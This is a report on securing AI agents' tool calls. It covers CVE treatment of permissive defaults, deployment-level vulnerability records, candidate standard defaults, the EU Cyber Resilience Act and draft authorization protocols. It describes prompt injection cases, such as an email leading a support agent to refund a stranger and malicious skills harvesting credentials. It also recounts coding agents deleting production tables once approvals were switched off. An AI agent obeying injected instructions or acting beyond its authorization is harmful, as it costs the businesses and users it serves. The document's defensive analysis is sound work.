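| Fixed, with a CVE identifier | 2 | Errors in how the agent interpreted shell commands |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 3 | Turning off approval by changing a settings file |
| Reported, with no outcome given | 10 | Fetching web pages, or writing outside the project folder, without approval |

Both identifiers went to ordinary programming errors. The reports of missing approvals, which are closest to a question of defaults, had no outcome when the paper appeared, so they can't be counted as rejected. But Lee and colleagues left out of the list every issue that a maker considered intended behavior and would not fix, and they don't say how many there were. At most two in 15 of all their reports had therefore led to an identifier by then.

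The makers rejected reports mainly on the grounds that the user starts the attack, for instance by opening a project that contains hostile text. Lee and colleagues reply that people search the web and copy other people's projects every day. Their reply seems right, because if opening a project counted as consent to any instructions in its files, almost no prompt injection against a coding agent could be a vulnerability.

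### Objections to recording defaults

The complaint that "insecure" is subjective is fair, but the surprise test is subjective too, because a default that surprises a shopkeeper may not surprise a security engineer. The test also makes running registered tools without approval easier to excuse as more libraries do it, because the behavior becomes more widely known. The CVE Program allows for opinion to change. It cites protocols that send data unencrypted, which people once accepted and CNAs now sometimes treat as vulnerabilities. A CVE record is weaker evidence of a flaw than many readers assume, because a CNA that can't reach a clear decision should still assign an identifier so that people can discuss the issue under a common name. Anyone who disagrees can have the record's status disputed.

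A second objection is that no single product causes the harm. The library, the model, the mailbox and the payment key can all work as documented, and the agent can still pay the stranger. The CVE rules treat conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination as one vulnerability, but their example is two programming errors that occur together. A record must also name at least one affected product. Here the retailer made the combination, and it could hardly name its own agent as the product, because CNAs should not assign identifiers to products that were never publicly available. I think the objection succeeds for combinations that a customer assembles, and CVE records are the wrong tool for them.

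There also isn't always a faulty version to replace, because the same release may be safe at one company and unsafe at another, depending on the settings. A scanner that matches version numbers would flag a company that had already turned approvals on, and clear one that had upgraded to a release with a better default but kept its old settings file. The CVE Program says CNAs should assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists, and several records in OX's list cover all versions. That justifies publishing a record as a warning, but a company still has to inspect its own settings to see whether it applies.

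The last objection is that the rules might discourage suppliers from fixing bad defaults. Under rule 4.1.3.6, when a supplier changes a default to address a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree that the vulnerability existed, so a supplier that fears a CVE record might leave the default alone. In the GitHub discussion, the CVE Program raised a similar worry, that suppliers might make worse design choices to avoid records. The rule covers only changes that address a vulnerability, so a supplier that starts asking for approval because customers want it has not conceded that a vulnerability existed. A supplier that keeps the old default may still get a record, since a Root can have another CNA issue one once the problem is public. How often suppliers hold back for this reason is unknown.

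### A record for the deployment

In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) propose a different record for combinations that no supplier made. A company would keep this record about its own systems, and use it to document what they call an agentic posture vulnerability. All three work for Bluebear Security, a security vendor, so they may have a commercial interest in companies having a new kind of problem to manage.

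A deployment has such a vulnerability if (1) the setup lasts beyond a single event, (2) it applies to a kind of task that people expect the agent to do, (3) the agent can cause a serious effect, and (4) that effect goes beyond what the agent's task and the company's policies allow, happens without a check that should come before it, or leaves too little evidence for anyone to govern it.

Salomon and colleagues describe a real team, which they keep anonymous. Three developers had switched off approvals in their coding agents, on machines that held credentials for production databases. During debugging, two of the agents deleted tables in production. The deletions were harmless and authorized, because the developers had recently created those tables as scratch space, but nothing in the setup would have protected an important table. A CVE record couldn't cover this, because authorized users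 had changed the approval setting and no product had malfunctioned. Salomon and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and make no claim about how common such setups are.

The retailer's record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | The customer-service agent, from the day it received the payment key |
| Mandate | Answer messages, and refund customers whom the retailer owes money |
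| Authority and gap | The agent can pay any account, and nothing checks the order first |
| Evidence | The agent's settings, and the log of the 450-euro refund |
| Owner and decision | The head of payments, who will fix the gap within a week |
| Remedy | Refuse any refund without a matching order |
| Proof of closure | A test in which refunds without an order fail on every copy of the agent |

The last field is the most useful because the test shows whether the agent can still make such a payment. Blocking the stranger's address would stop one email but leave the gap open.

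These records don't replace CVE records, because if a thousand companies use the same library with the same default, each has to discover the gap for itself, and the supplier may never hear about it. Applying the definition also requires someone to decide which checks a task needs, much as someone has to decide what a product's implicit policy is.

### Declared security boundaries

Suppliers could reduce arguments over implicit policies by writing explicit ones. Allbery (2025), who maintains free software, suggested this on a security mailing list in *Questionable CVE's reported against dnsmasq*. The dispute there was about conventional network software, in which researchers had reported flaws that mattered only if an attacker could already write to the program's configuration file. Allbery wanted a way for projects to declare their security boundaries in at least partly machine-readable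 form. CNAs could then compare each report with the declaration, with a person handling the difficult cases.

For a coding agent that uses MCP, two lines of such a declaration might be:

`start command: trusted; whoever sets it can run any code, by design`

`web content: untrusted; it must never change the start command`

The first line would let a CNA quickly reject a report that the developer can run code by setting the command. The second would make the Windsurf flaw a vulnerability by the supplier's own account. MCP's security policy already does some of this in prose, with its list of intentional behaviors and its statement about stdio.

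Allbery doesn't expect people to agree on where a boundary ought to be. But anyone can look up the boundary the maintainer intended, and a user who wants a different one can choose other software or enforce it separately. This works best for users who read the maintainer's declaration before they install the software. A supplier could accurately declare that its library runs every registered tool without asking for approval. The retailer would still lose its 450 euros unless it added a check or a standard required the supplier to ship a stricter default.

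## Should standards set the defaults?

A CVE record helps the retailer only after somebody has found an unsafe default, reported it and persuaded a CNA to record it. A standard could prescribe a safe default before the library ships. But "standard" can mean several kinds of document, and most of them aren't binding on suppliers.

A protocol specification, such as MCP, defines the messages that let separately built programs work together. A security profile narrows the options in an existing specification for one use. The IETF draft *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026) would do this for agents. A guideline gives advice. For example, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. Under a certification scheme, an examiner checks a product and issues a certificate. A law applies whether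 or not a supplier agrees to it.

| Kind of document | Who has to follow it | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol specification | Developers who choose to implement it | Other software may not work with theirs, and they can't truthfully claim to conform |
| Security profile | Developers who adopt it, often because a partner requires it | The partner may refuse to connect |
| Guideline | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to it | Nothing, with the same exception |
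| Certification scheme | Suppliers that want the certificate | The examiner refuses or withdraws it |
| Law | Everyone within its scope | An authority can impose penalties |

### The case for a common starting point

Each vulnerability record addresses only one product. OX Security's twelve records describe much the same mistake in twelve products, and developers of new products can still make it. A standard that let only the operator set the start command would cover new products before their release. Without such a standard, companies devise their own solutions. Uchibeke cites an industry survey in which 27.2% of engineering teams had replaced their framework's authorization with fixed rules of their own.

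A standard would also help buyers. Today the retailer has little information for choosing a safe MCP server. Popularity is a poor guide, because Kraishan found no detectable rank correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of weaknesses the scanner reported. If a standard were precise enough to test against, the retailer could require conformance in the purchase contract and ask for the test results.

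Standards and vulnerability records can also support each other. A permissive default is hard to classify under the CVE definition because it is often unclear whose security policy the default violates. Suppose a library's supplier claims to follow a standard under which no tool runs without a rule that allows it. If the library then runs `issue_refund` without such a rule, it violates a policy the supplier has publicly accepted, and a CNA no longer has to guess what users could reasonably expect. Standards writers can in turn use vulnerability records to see which defaults have caused trouble.

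A permissive standard can help suppliers defend leaving authorization off. Because MCP makes authorization optional, the supplier of a server that doesn't require it can argue that the server complies with the standard and therefore has no vulnerability, although the CVE rules still allow a CVE record for it.

### What MCP and Agent Skills leave to implementers

Agent Skills is an open format for packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Anthropic introduced it in October 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation now governs both it and MCP. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) compares the two specifications on what they settle and what they leave to each implementer.

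| Matter | MCP | Agent Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Form of a capability | Named tools with typed arguments | Instructions in ordinary language, often with scripts |
| Declaring what it needs | Partial, and enforcement depends on the client | Optional, with no duty to enforce it |
| Approval | Clients may ask about each call | One approval at installation lasts for all later sessions, even if the content changes |
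| Where code runs, how well it is isolated, what it can reach | Up to the implementer | Up to the implementer |

The tool declaration in a skill is the clearest case of a rule with no specified effect. A skill can list the tools it may use in its `allowed-tools` field, but the specification doesn't define what the software that runs the skill should do with the list. Anthropic's Claude Code applies the list when it authorizes calls, but the company's Agent SDK library doesn't read it. If the retailer installs a skill that lists only `read_mail`, the skill could still call `issue_refund` under the SDK, provided the retailer's application offers that tool.

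Isolation varies in the same way. A skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but can have all of the user's rights under Claude Code, which now offers isolation as an option. Li, Wu and colleagues observe that nobody can tell whether a given sandbox is strict enough, because no one had to specify what the skill needs.

They also report that a campaign of malicious skills reached more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026 and collected login keys and cloud credentials. Binding declarations wouldn't have stopped the whole campaign, since an attacker can declare broad needs and many users will accept them, but they would have let the software enforce limits on skills that declared narrow needs.

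### Five candidate defaults

A default belongs in a standard if engineers interpret it the same way, a laboratory can test it, and it is practical for developers to keep.

| Candidate default | Clarity | Test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework denies unregistered tools | Good, once "registered" means that a rule names the tool | Add a tool without a rule and call it | A rule for each new tool |
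| Irreversible calls need confirmation or prior authorization | Poor | Possible only for tools that somebody has labeled | Reviewers' time, or the work of writing limits |
| Local servers accept connections only from the same machine | Good | Try to connect from a second machine | Extra setup for containers and remote use |
| Authentication stays on unless somebody explicitly turns it off | Good | Start the server with no settings and call it without credentials | Creating a first credential |
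| The framework refuses calls when the check fails | Good, once there is a time limit | Stop the policy service and make a call | Work stops during an outage |

To be useful, the first default must also deny tools that the developer has registered but no rule mentions. Read literally, it covers only unregistered tools, which would change very little because a framework can't run a tool whose code nobody has given it. The broader version would have stopped `issue_store_credit`, the tool that the retailer's developer forgot to list for review. It also means that if the owner of an MCP server adds a tool, customers' agents can't use it until each customer writes a rule. The default is meant to have this effect, though some people will find it annoying.

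The rule on irreversible calls is the hardest to write. The retailer can ask for a refund to be returned but may never get the money, and it can't recall an email at all. Yan found that a model can't reliably sort tools by consequence. A standard could avoid this problem by treating every tool as irreversible until its developer marks it otherwise. A laboratory could test for that default, but developers in a hurry might mark every tool as reversible.

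"Prior authorization" also needs a definition. An agent that runs overnight needs a way to pay refunds without waiting for someone to approve each one, but a loosely written rule would allow blanket authorization of all refunds. The authorization should at least limit the amount and the recipient. Those limits vary so much between businesses that this default fits better in a profile for one industry than in a rule for every framework.

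Restricting a local server to connections from its own machine takes little work and is easy to test. The test should include a request from a web page on another site, because of the browser problem described earlier. The main exception is a server in a container, which usually has to accept connections from outside the container before its host can reach it.

If a standard lets developers turn off authentication only by explicit choice, a developer who copies a template with authentication already off has made that choice only in a technical sense. The standard can require a setting whose name states the effect, such as `allow_anonymous_calls`, and a warning each time the server starts, but it can't make developers think about the choice.

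### A requirement that a laboratory could test

The last of the five could read as follows:

> If the authorization check returns no valid decision within five seconds, the framework must refuse the tool call and log the refusal. Only a named setting, off by default, may change this. The log must mark every call that runs because of that setting.

The exception follows Uchibeke, whose specification lets operators allow calls through during development or migration if the log records the override. A laboratory could test the requirement in five steps:

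1. Install the framework on a clean machine and set only the address of the policy service.
2. Register a test tool that adds one line to a file each time it runs.
3. Have the policy service allow one call, and confirm that the file has one line.
4. Repeat the call with the service stopped, with an empty reply, with a malformed reply and with a reply that arrives after ten seconds.
5. Pass the framework if the file still has one line and the log shows four refusals.

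The tester writes the calls by hand, so the result doesn't depend on a model's behavior. The time limit is more debatable, because the monitoring models in Claude Code and Codex CLI kept actions blocked through one to three minutes of retries, which is safe but would fail a five-second limit. The standard's writers would have to decide whether the limit is meant for security or convenience. Passing the test also doesn't show that the policy is good.

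The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google contributed to the Linux Foundation, governs messages between agents from different makers. A2A's guide for businesses says that agents that use tools or databases "MUST enforce appropriate authorization before performing sensitive actions". The guide suggests OAuth scopes for controlling access to an agent's skills but names no mechanism for authorizing these sensitive actions. Two testers could reasonably disagree about which actions are sensitive and which checks are appropriate. The retailer could claim to comply by prompting its model to assess whether a refund seems justified.

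The protocol's later text takes the same approach. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that develops identity tools for agents, reports that the current release of A2A leaves authorization logic "implementation-specific". A2A standardizes when an agent asks for authorization, but others must define what that authorization permits. AGNTCY also describes a narrower rule that a laboratory could test. Under this rule, an agent must not assume that a credential obtained partway through a task covers later messages on that task, unless the implementation, the issuer or an extension specifies that it does.

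### Encryption on the web and sender checks in email

Two older technologies started with permissive defaults and tightened them over decades.

Netscape released its first public version of SSL, a protocol for encrypting web connections, in 1995. The IETF published a successor, TLS, in 1999. Encryption remained optional for websites, and many used it only for logins and payments. When the IETF published HTTP/2 in May 2015, the specification allowed unencrypted connections, but the main browser makers supported it only with encryption. In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service, began giving the public free certificates. Before then, site owners had usually had to buy them. From July 2018 Google's Chrome browser marked every unencrypted page "Not secure".

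Email providers took longer to require authentication. The 1982 standard for sending mail, SMTP, had no way to check that a message came from the sender it named. In 2006 the IETF published SPF, which lets a domain list the servers that may send its mail, and in 2007 it published DKIM, which adds a digital signature. In 2012 a group of companies released DMARC, which lets a domain's owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails those checks. All three were optional, but in February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring them from anyone who sends bulk mail to their users.

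In both cases a published specification made protection possible, but companies that controlled access to users did much to make it normal. Lower costs also helped, as with the free certificates. The makers of the large host applications have similar power over agent tools. They could refuse to connect to a remote server that accepts calls without authentication.

The email rules also show how a supplier can meet a requirement without adding much protection. Google and Yahoo accept a DMARC record with the policy "none", by which a domain owner asks receivers to take no action on mail that fails. Similarly, a framework whose policy engine logs its decisions without enforcing them could satisfy a carelessly written standard.

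### Objections to prescribed defaults

Some designers argue that a general protocol should stay neutral. MCP connects agents to public archives as well as payment services, and its maintainers can't know which calls matter. That is a good reason to keep refund limits out of MCP, but a weaker argument against the candidate defaults, most of which apply only when nobody has made a decision. HTTP/2 is a precedent for a compromise, since its specification left encryption optional but browsers required it. An MCP profile could similarly require the defaults while the base protocol stayed neutral. However, a retailer who read "supports MCP" on a product page would still have to ask whether the product followed the profile.

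A second worry is that early rules preserve bad designs. A law that copied MCP's March 2025 rules would have held developers to a design that the maintainers replaced three months later. Similarly, the web encryption protocol SSL 3.0 dates from 1996, and the IETF prohibited it only in June 2015, eight months after researchers published a serious attack on it.

The usual remedy is to prescribe a result and leave the mechanism open. The five-second requirement isn't tied to OAuth, Cedar or any other technology, so a better policy engine could replace the current one without a change to the standard. But a required result can also be wrong. In April 2014 Yahoo used a DMARC policy to tell receivers to reject mail that appeared to come from its users but failed the checks. Mailing lists resend messages from their own servers, so many legitimate messages failed. A rule that refuses every call after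 a failed check could likewise stop an agent from shutting down a faulty machine, and the explicit override is there for such cases.

The objection that one default can't suit both a laptop and a bank holds for approval rules but not for some basic protections. A programmer trying out an agent on test files doesn't need two people to approve each change, while a bank may want that for a large transfer. But neither benefits from a local server that strangers can reach, or from a framework that runs tool calls when its authorization check is broken. A standard can require protection against both problems everywhere and leave approval rules to profiles.

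Large suppliers may also write rules that suit them. The guideline by Rosomakho and colleagues lists employees of OpenAI, Okta, Ping Identity and Zscaler among its authors, and the last three companies sell identity or security products. Uchibeke, whose company develops the Open Agent Passport, has proposed it as an extension to A2A. These interests don't make their advice wrong, and people who build such systems know where they fail. The danger is a requirement that only a few companies can afford to meet, such as a signed decision from an accredited service for every call. A volunteer who maintains a small framework could run the five-step test in an afternoon. Free public tests make it harder to use a standard to keep out smaller developers, though they don't remove the influence of large suppliers.

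Strict designs can also lose customers. ChatGPT Plugins, OpenAI's earlier system for connecting tools, limited each plugin to a declared set of operations and required a review before publication. OpenAI shut it down in April 2024. Li, Wu and colleagues attribute its low adoption mainly to the programming skill plugins required and their inability to describe longer procedures. The strict design partly caused the second problem, because a plugin could do only what its definition listed. MCP and Agent Skills offered more freedom and spread quickly. None of the five candidate defaults limits what a developer can build, so the low adoption of Plugins is weak evidence against them.

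### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to supply products "with a secure by default configuration" and to let users reset them to their original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. The duty depends on a risk assessment by the manufacturer, and the Act doesn't list which settings are secure. Authorities can fine a manufacturer that breaches the duty up to 15 million euros or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

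The Act covers hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU that can connect to a device or network. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of July 2026 official guidance, the Act covers software only if users receive it and run it on their own systems. Software that users reach only over the internet is usually outside the Act. It also covers remote processing if the manufacturer is responsible for it and an installed product needs it to work. A coding agent that runs on a laptop and depends on its maker's own model could therefore bring that remote service into scope.

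#### Open-source software

Many agent frameworks are free and open-source, and the Act treats their suppliers according to how they earn money.

| Supplier | Likely position |
|---|---|
| A person who publishes a free library and doesn't monetize it | Outside the Act |
| A foundation or company that gives sustained support to a free library meant for commercial use | A steward, with lighter duties and no fines |
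| A company that offers both a free and a paid version | A manufacturer for the paid version and a steward for the free one |
| A company that uses a free library to earn money from its other products or services | Possibly a manufacturer |
| A retailer that builds an agent only for itself | Apparently outside, because it supplies the agent to nobody |

Stewards must write down a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, according to OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation. The last two rows of the table are the least certain. Orrick explains that selling optional support separately doesn't turn a free library into a commercial product, but using the library to monetize another service can. If a company gives away an agent library and sells hosting for it, whether the library counts as commercial may depend on how closely the two are connected.

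#### How the duty could reach an agent framework

Suppose a software company sells shops an installable customer-service agent built on a free library that runs every registered tool. As the manufacturer under the Act, the company isn't responsible for the library's own compliance, but it must check the components it uses and make sure its finished product meets the Act's requirements. So it must add its own authorization check or choose another library. The Act can therefore put pressure on the library's maintainers even though they have no duties under it.

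A supplier that sells the library as a separate product is in a different position. Sorena AI's *FAQ item index* (2026), a vendor's summary of the European Commission's answers to common questions, explains that the maker of a component is responsible for the configuration in which it ships, but not for how a customer later reconfigures it. A supplier could argue that a library shipped without tools is harmless, but that argument is harder to make for a product that ships with a shell tool already switched on.

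According to Sorena AI, the law requires a default configuration to be secure for the product's intended and reasonably expected use, but not to be as locked down as possible. A customer-service agent will certainly read email from strangers, so its manufacturer can hardly call prompt injection unforeseeable. The Act also requires protection of "commands, programs and configuration" against manipulation that the user hasn't authorized. A regulator could plausibly apply this requirement to an email that makes an agent pay a stranger. The requirement fits less well when the model makes the same payment by mistake, because nobody has manipulated anything.

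*AI Agents Under EU Law*, a legal analysis from April 2026, identifies a related limit in the Cyber Resilience Act. It describes the Act as the EU product law whose scope "most naturally captures AI agents", including those that the AI Act doesn't class as high-risk. But because the Cyber Resilience Act covers cybersecurity, it can't require that an agent avoid harming people in normal operation.

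The Act requires protection from unauthorized access "by appropriate control mechanisms", the kind of vague language that also makes A2A's rule hard to test. Unlike A2A, the Act has authorities to enforce it and a process for adding detail. European standards bodies are writing harmonized standards, and a manufacturer that follows one can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The five candidate defaults could go into such a standard. *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026) found that, as of 13 September 2026, no harmonized standards for the Act had appeared in the EU's Official Journal, where they must be published before manufacturers can rely on them in this way. On its own *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the European Commission expects more standards by 30 October 2027, only six weeks before the main duties begin.

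Any company may set stricter cybersecurity conditions than the Act's for what it buys, even though national governments can't add their own conditions for selling products that the Act covers. The retailer could therefore demand the five-step test from its suppliers now.

#### The dates

The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents has applied since 11 September 2026 and covers products already on sale. Manufacturers must send a first report within 24 hours, according to Fermigier. The other main duties, including the one on default configurations, apply from 11 December 2027.

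Products that reach the market before that date are exempt from those duties unless someone substantially modifies them later. Orrick says an update can count as a substantial modification if it changes the product's intended purpose or significantly alters its cybersecurity risk. Correcting a label in an old email assistant wouldn't bring it under the Act. An update that let the assistant pay refunds probably would, and the manufacturer would then have to assess the risk of the new payment tool.

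A few suppliers already connect their agent software to the Act. In its statement *Cyber Resilience Act*, eSeGeCe, which sells networking components, gives the duty on default configurations as one reason for its recent security work. One change it lists restricts which websites may call its MCP server through a user's browser.

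## What standards bodies are writing and the gaps they leave

While European standards bodies work on the details of the Cyber Resilience Act, several others are writing documents about agents. Most of these documents cover how an agent proves its identity and obtains a token, and few cover whether a particular tool call should run.

### From a draft to a standard

The IETF publishes work in progress as Internet-Drafts, and anyone may submit one. An individual draft has its author's surname in its file name, as in `draft-hardt-oauth-aauth-protocol`, and represents only the author's view. It expires after six months unless a newer version replaces it. If a working group adopts the draft, the group takes control of the text, and the file name then begins with `draft-ietf-`. Adoption means the group wants to work on the problem, though it may not agree with every sentence. If the group and the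 IETF's reviewers later approve the text, the IETF publishes it as an RFC. Some RFCs are standards and others only give information.

Flanagan (2026) points out in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that a working group may discuss a proposal without having accepted it. This matters to the retailer because suppliers can advertise support for a document at any stage. A payment company that says it supports AAuth could mean either of two unrelated proposals, one of which has expired.

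### Agents as workloads

The guideline by Rosomakho and colleagues has advanced further than the other agent proposals described here. By September 2026 the IETF's WIMSE group had adopted it and renamed it `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. WIMSE develops ways for workloads (running programs) to identify themselves across computer systems. The guideline's model, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), treats an agent as a workload.

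For a refund, the July 2026 text would work like this:

1. A provisioning service checks the agent's software and the machine it runs on. It then issues a short-lived credential that ties a cryptographic key to the agent's identifier.
2. The employee logs in to the authorization server and consents, and the agent authenticates there with its own credential.
3. The authorization server issues an access token that names the agent in one claim and the employee in another.
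4. The agent presents the token to the payment service, which must use both names, along with the token's other claims, when it decides whether to allow the refund.

The payment service could then apply both the employee's 500-euro limit and the agent's 100-euro limit. Rosomakho and colleagues call static API keys, like the one the retailer started with, an antipattern for agent identity. They also forbid giving the language model access to any credential, so that an email can't cause it to reveal one.

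An access token usually covers many refunds. If the payment company passes it between internal services, an intruder who finds it in a log could use it for a new payment. AIMS recommends exchanging it for a transaction token, which is tied to one transaction and its details, so an intruder couldn't raise the amount. If the model has requested 450 euros for a stranger, though, the transaction token prevents changes to that amount but doesn't stop the payment.

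Under AIMS, a click in the agent's own window doesn't count as authorization unless the system ties it to a grant from the authorization server. One existing protocol can send a request to the employee's phone, but it assumes that the client starts the exchange, which fits poorly when a need for approval arises halfway through a task. Lombardo's *Assembly Required* describes a newer draft that addresses this, the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge. When a specific refund needs more authorization, the payment service issues a signed challenge. The agent passes the challenge to a client application, which takes it to the authorization server. That server obtains the approval and issues a token for the one transaction. Because the payment service writes the challenge, it could include the amount and the payee, so the employee wouldn't have to rely on the model's description.

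AIMS applies only after somebody has worked out which permissions a task needs. Rosomakho and colleagues call a task such as "Answer the messages that came in overnight" a mission, and they treat translating a mission into permissions as out of scope. AuthBench found that leading models do this translation badly. The documents that AIMS builds on are also unfinished. The IETF's June 2026 list, *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, shows seven adopted drafts and no RFC.

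*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an individual draft, adapts AIMS to platforms that host many agents for one customer. A company may create an agent for every chat channel or code repository, and nobody registers each one with every outside service, so the agents share a credential. In Carleton's design, an administrator configures the authorization server once to trust the platform. The platform then signs a short statement containing the agent's identifier and properties, such as its group, and the agent exchanges the statement for an access token. The outside service, such as a payment service, decides which permissions go with which properties.

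When the retailer retires an agent, the platform stops signing statements, but the agent may keep some access for a while:

`longest remaining access = statement's remaining life + access token's life`

The statement in Carleton's example lasts five minutes, so with a token that lasts 15 minutes, a retired agent could keep access for up to 20 minutes. Carleton leaves out agents that act for a user and describes the draft as exploratory, with most sections still placeholders.

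### A server that represents the person

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a new protocol instead of another layer on OAuth, although Hardt edited the OAuth 2.0 specification. The proposal is an individual draft, and its eleventh revision appeared in September 2026. Each agent has its own identifier and signs every request with its own key, so a thief can't use a copied token without the key.

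The main addition is the person server, which represents the person or organization responsible for the agent. That person or organization chooses the server, which handles consent and records what the agent did.

| Token | Who issues it | What it tells the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Agent token | The agent provider, which manages agents' identities | Which agent holds the key |
| Person token | The person server | For whom the agent acts, without granting any permission |
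| Resource token | The tool's server | What access the agent needs |
| Auth token | The person server, or an access server that applies the tool owner's policy | Who the person is, what access the agent has, or both |
| Session token | The tool's server | That this server has already authorized the agent in its own way |

A tool's server can request as much information about a call as it needs. In the simplest of the five access modes, it receives only the calling agent's identity. In others, it receives the person's identity, what the person consented to, or the access server's decision.

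Suppose the payment service wants the employee's consent. The agent presents a person token, and the payment service replies with a resource token for the refund. The agent takes the resource token to the person server, which obtains the employee's consent if necessary and returns an auth token. The agent signs its request with the key tied to the auth token. The payment service can check the signature, the employee's identity and the scope, and then apply its own rules. In this mode, however, the payment service never receives the agent's identifier, so it could enforce the employee's limit of 500 euros but would have to leave the agent's limit of 100 euros to the person server.

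Hardt also addresses the problem that AIMS leaves out. An agent can propose a mission, with a plain-language description and a list of tools, for the person and the person server to approve. The person server logs the agent's requests during the mission and uses the log to assess whether each new request fits the mission's intent. In the overnight inbox example, it might detect that the agent is trying to send money when the employee asked for replies to email.

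How good that judgment is depends on who runs the person server. Hardt deliberately didn't make missions a policy language, and his design doesn't enforce the list of approved tools. The log records interactions between the agent and the person server, so a tool call that needs no new token may appear there only if the agent reports it. Flanagan's *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026) reports that the proposal is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, so it may develop outside the IETF.

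### A token for a customer on the telephone

The other *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) deals with customers who phone or text a support agent and therefore can't open a consent page in a browser. Companies have usually given support bots a service account that can reach every customer's data. The paper argues that this is too dangerous with a language model, which may confuse one customer with another, either by mistake or because a caller tricks it.

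In this design, the agent asks the caller for several personal details, such as a full name, birth date and the last four digits of a social security number, and sends them to the authorization server. The server issues a token only if all the details match one customer, and the token works only for that customer's data. If the retailer had applied the same rule to email, a stranger who knew only a customer's name could not have obtained the home address, because the agent would have had no token for that customer's record.

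The protection against a model's mistakes depends on most combinations of details matching nobody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 customers are called John Smith and the model gets one caller's birth date wrong. If there are 10,000 possible four-digit numbers and about 20,000 plausible birth dates, all equally likely, the chance that the wrong combination matches another John Smith is about

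`1,000 / (10,000 × 20,000) = 1/200,000`

The calculation doesn't help against a caller who has stolen a customer's details. That caller would receive a valid token, much as they would fool a human operator.

A customer's token also doesn't establish that the retailer owes a refund, since the customer has no authority over the retailer's money. In Rosenberg and White's draft, a human employee approves requests for actions that need more privilege. The agent supplies the requested scopes and a reason, and the authorization server must show the employee the reason word for word. If the model writes the reason, a persuasive caller can influence what the employee reads. The tool's server would receive an ordinary access token, and the draft doesn't explain how that server could find out which details the caller gave. The draft left much of the exchange "to be filled in" and expired in April 2026.

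### The OAuth group's autumn meetings

The IETF's OAuth group held several online meetings in September 2026 and scheduled more for October. According to Flanagan, the group is examining whether some of OAuth's assumptions still hold as authorization becomes more dynamic and agents act with less human involvement.

The meeting on 14 September was about stolen tokens. The group discussed a proposal in which the authorization server ties the token to a key that the client controls, and the client signs its requests with that key. The payment service checks the signature as well as the token. OAuth already has one method for this, called DPoP, but the new proposal would use a general IETF standard for signing web requests. AIMS and Hardt's protocol also use that standard, so the rival designs may share a good deal of code.

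Signed requests would stop a thief who copied the agent's token from a log, but not the refund to the stranger, because the retailer's own agent would sign that request.

Other proposals are at an earlier stage. In *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare agents' needs with OAuth and its common extensions and find fundamental mismatches. The document is an individual draft, and listing gaps doesn't commit the group to closing them.

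### One interface for every policy engine

A token reaches the payment service only after the agent has decided to make a call. The retailer also needs the framework or gateway to check the call with a policy engine first, and these engines have tended to use different interfaces. The AuthZEN working group at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains the login standard OpenID Connect, has standardized this exchange in a finished specification, the Authorization API.

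The enforcement point sends a subject, an action, a resource and optional context. The policy engine replies with a decision that is true or false. For the refund, the exchange might contain:

`subject: support-agent; action: issue_refund; resource: order 48213`

`context: employee 117, amount 450 EUR`

`decision: false`

The retailer could change its policy engine without rewriting the hook in its framework. The interface also separates a refusal from an error, which is useful for a framework that has to fail closed. But the interface doesn't require any framework to call the policy engine before a tool call, and it doesn't establish where the facts in a request came from. The engine has to check separately whether the model made up the order number.

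*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards institute, names AuthZEN as a way to make detailed authorization easier to deploy at scale. Lombardo says AIMS allows for its use, but neither the post nor AIMS requires it.

The OpenID Foundation also maintains the Shared Signals Framework, through which one service can tell another that an account has been disabled or a session revoked. AIMS makes subscribing optional, but a service that receives such a signal must stop relying on the affected tokens. If the retailer shut down a faulty agent, a subscribed payment service could refuse the agent's token before the token expired.

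The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, concludes that current frameworks can handle simple agents, but that access control at scale and delegated authority remain open problems. In its response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) says that agents need detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing.

### Who decides what MCP requires

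The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has governed MCP since December 2025. Its board handles money, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers control the technical rules. Anyone who wants the protocol to require authorization therefore has to persuade the maintainers, as Lauber did with the recommendation to identify the authorization server in each response.

This arrangement lets MCP change much faster than an IETF document, and MCP had five versions between November 2024 and July 2026. It also lets the maintainers build on proposals that other bodies haven't finished. Carleton mentions a proposed MCP extension that would let a hosted agent use its platform's identity to reach MCP servers.

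The maintainers have more influence over working software than most of the bodies in this section because many developers download their kits. They could make a safe setting common by building it into the kits, even if it remained optional in the protocol text. The foundation could help by paying for tests or reserving a label for products that pass them.

### NIST's project for enterprises

Many buyers and auditors use NIST's publications, although NIST can't order private companies to configure agents in a particular way. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to show how existing identity standards apply to agents. NIST would build an example in its laboratories with commercial products and publish a practice guide.

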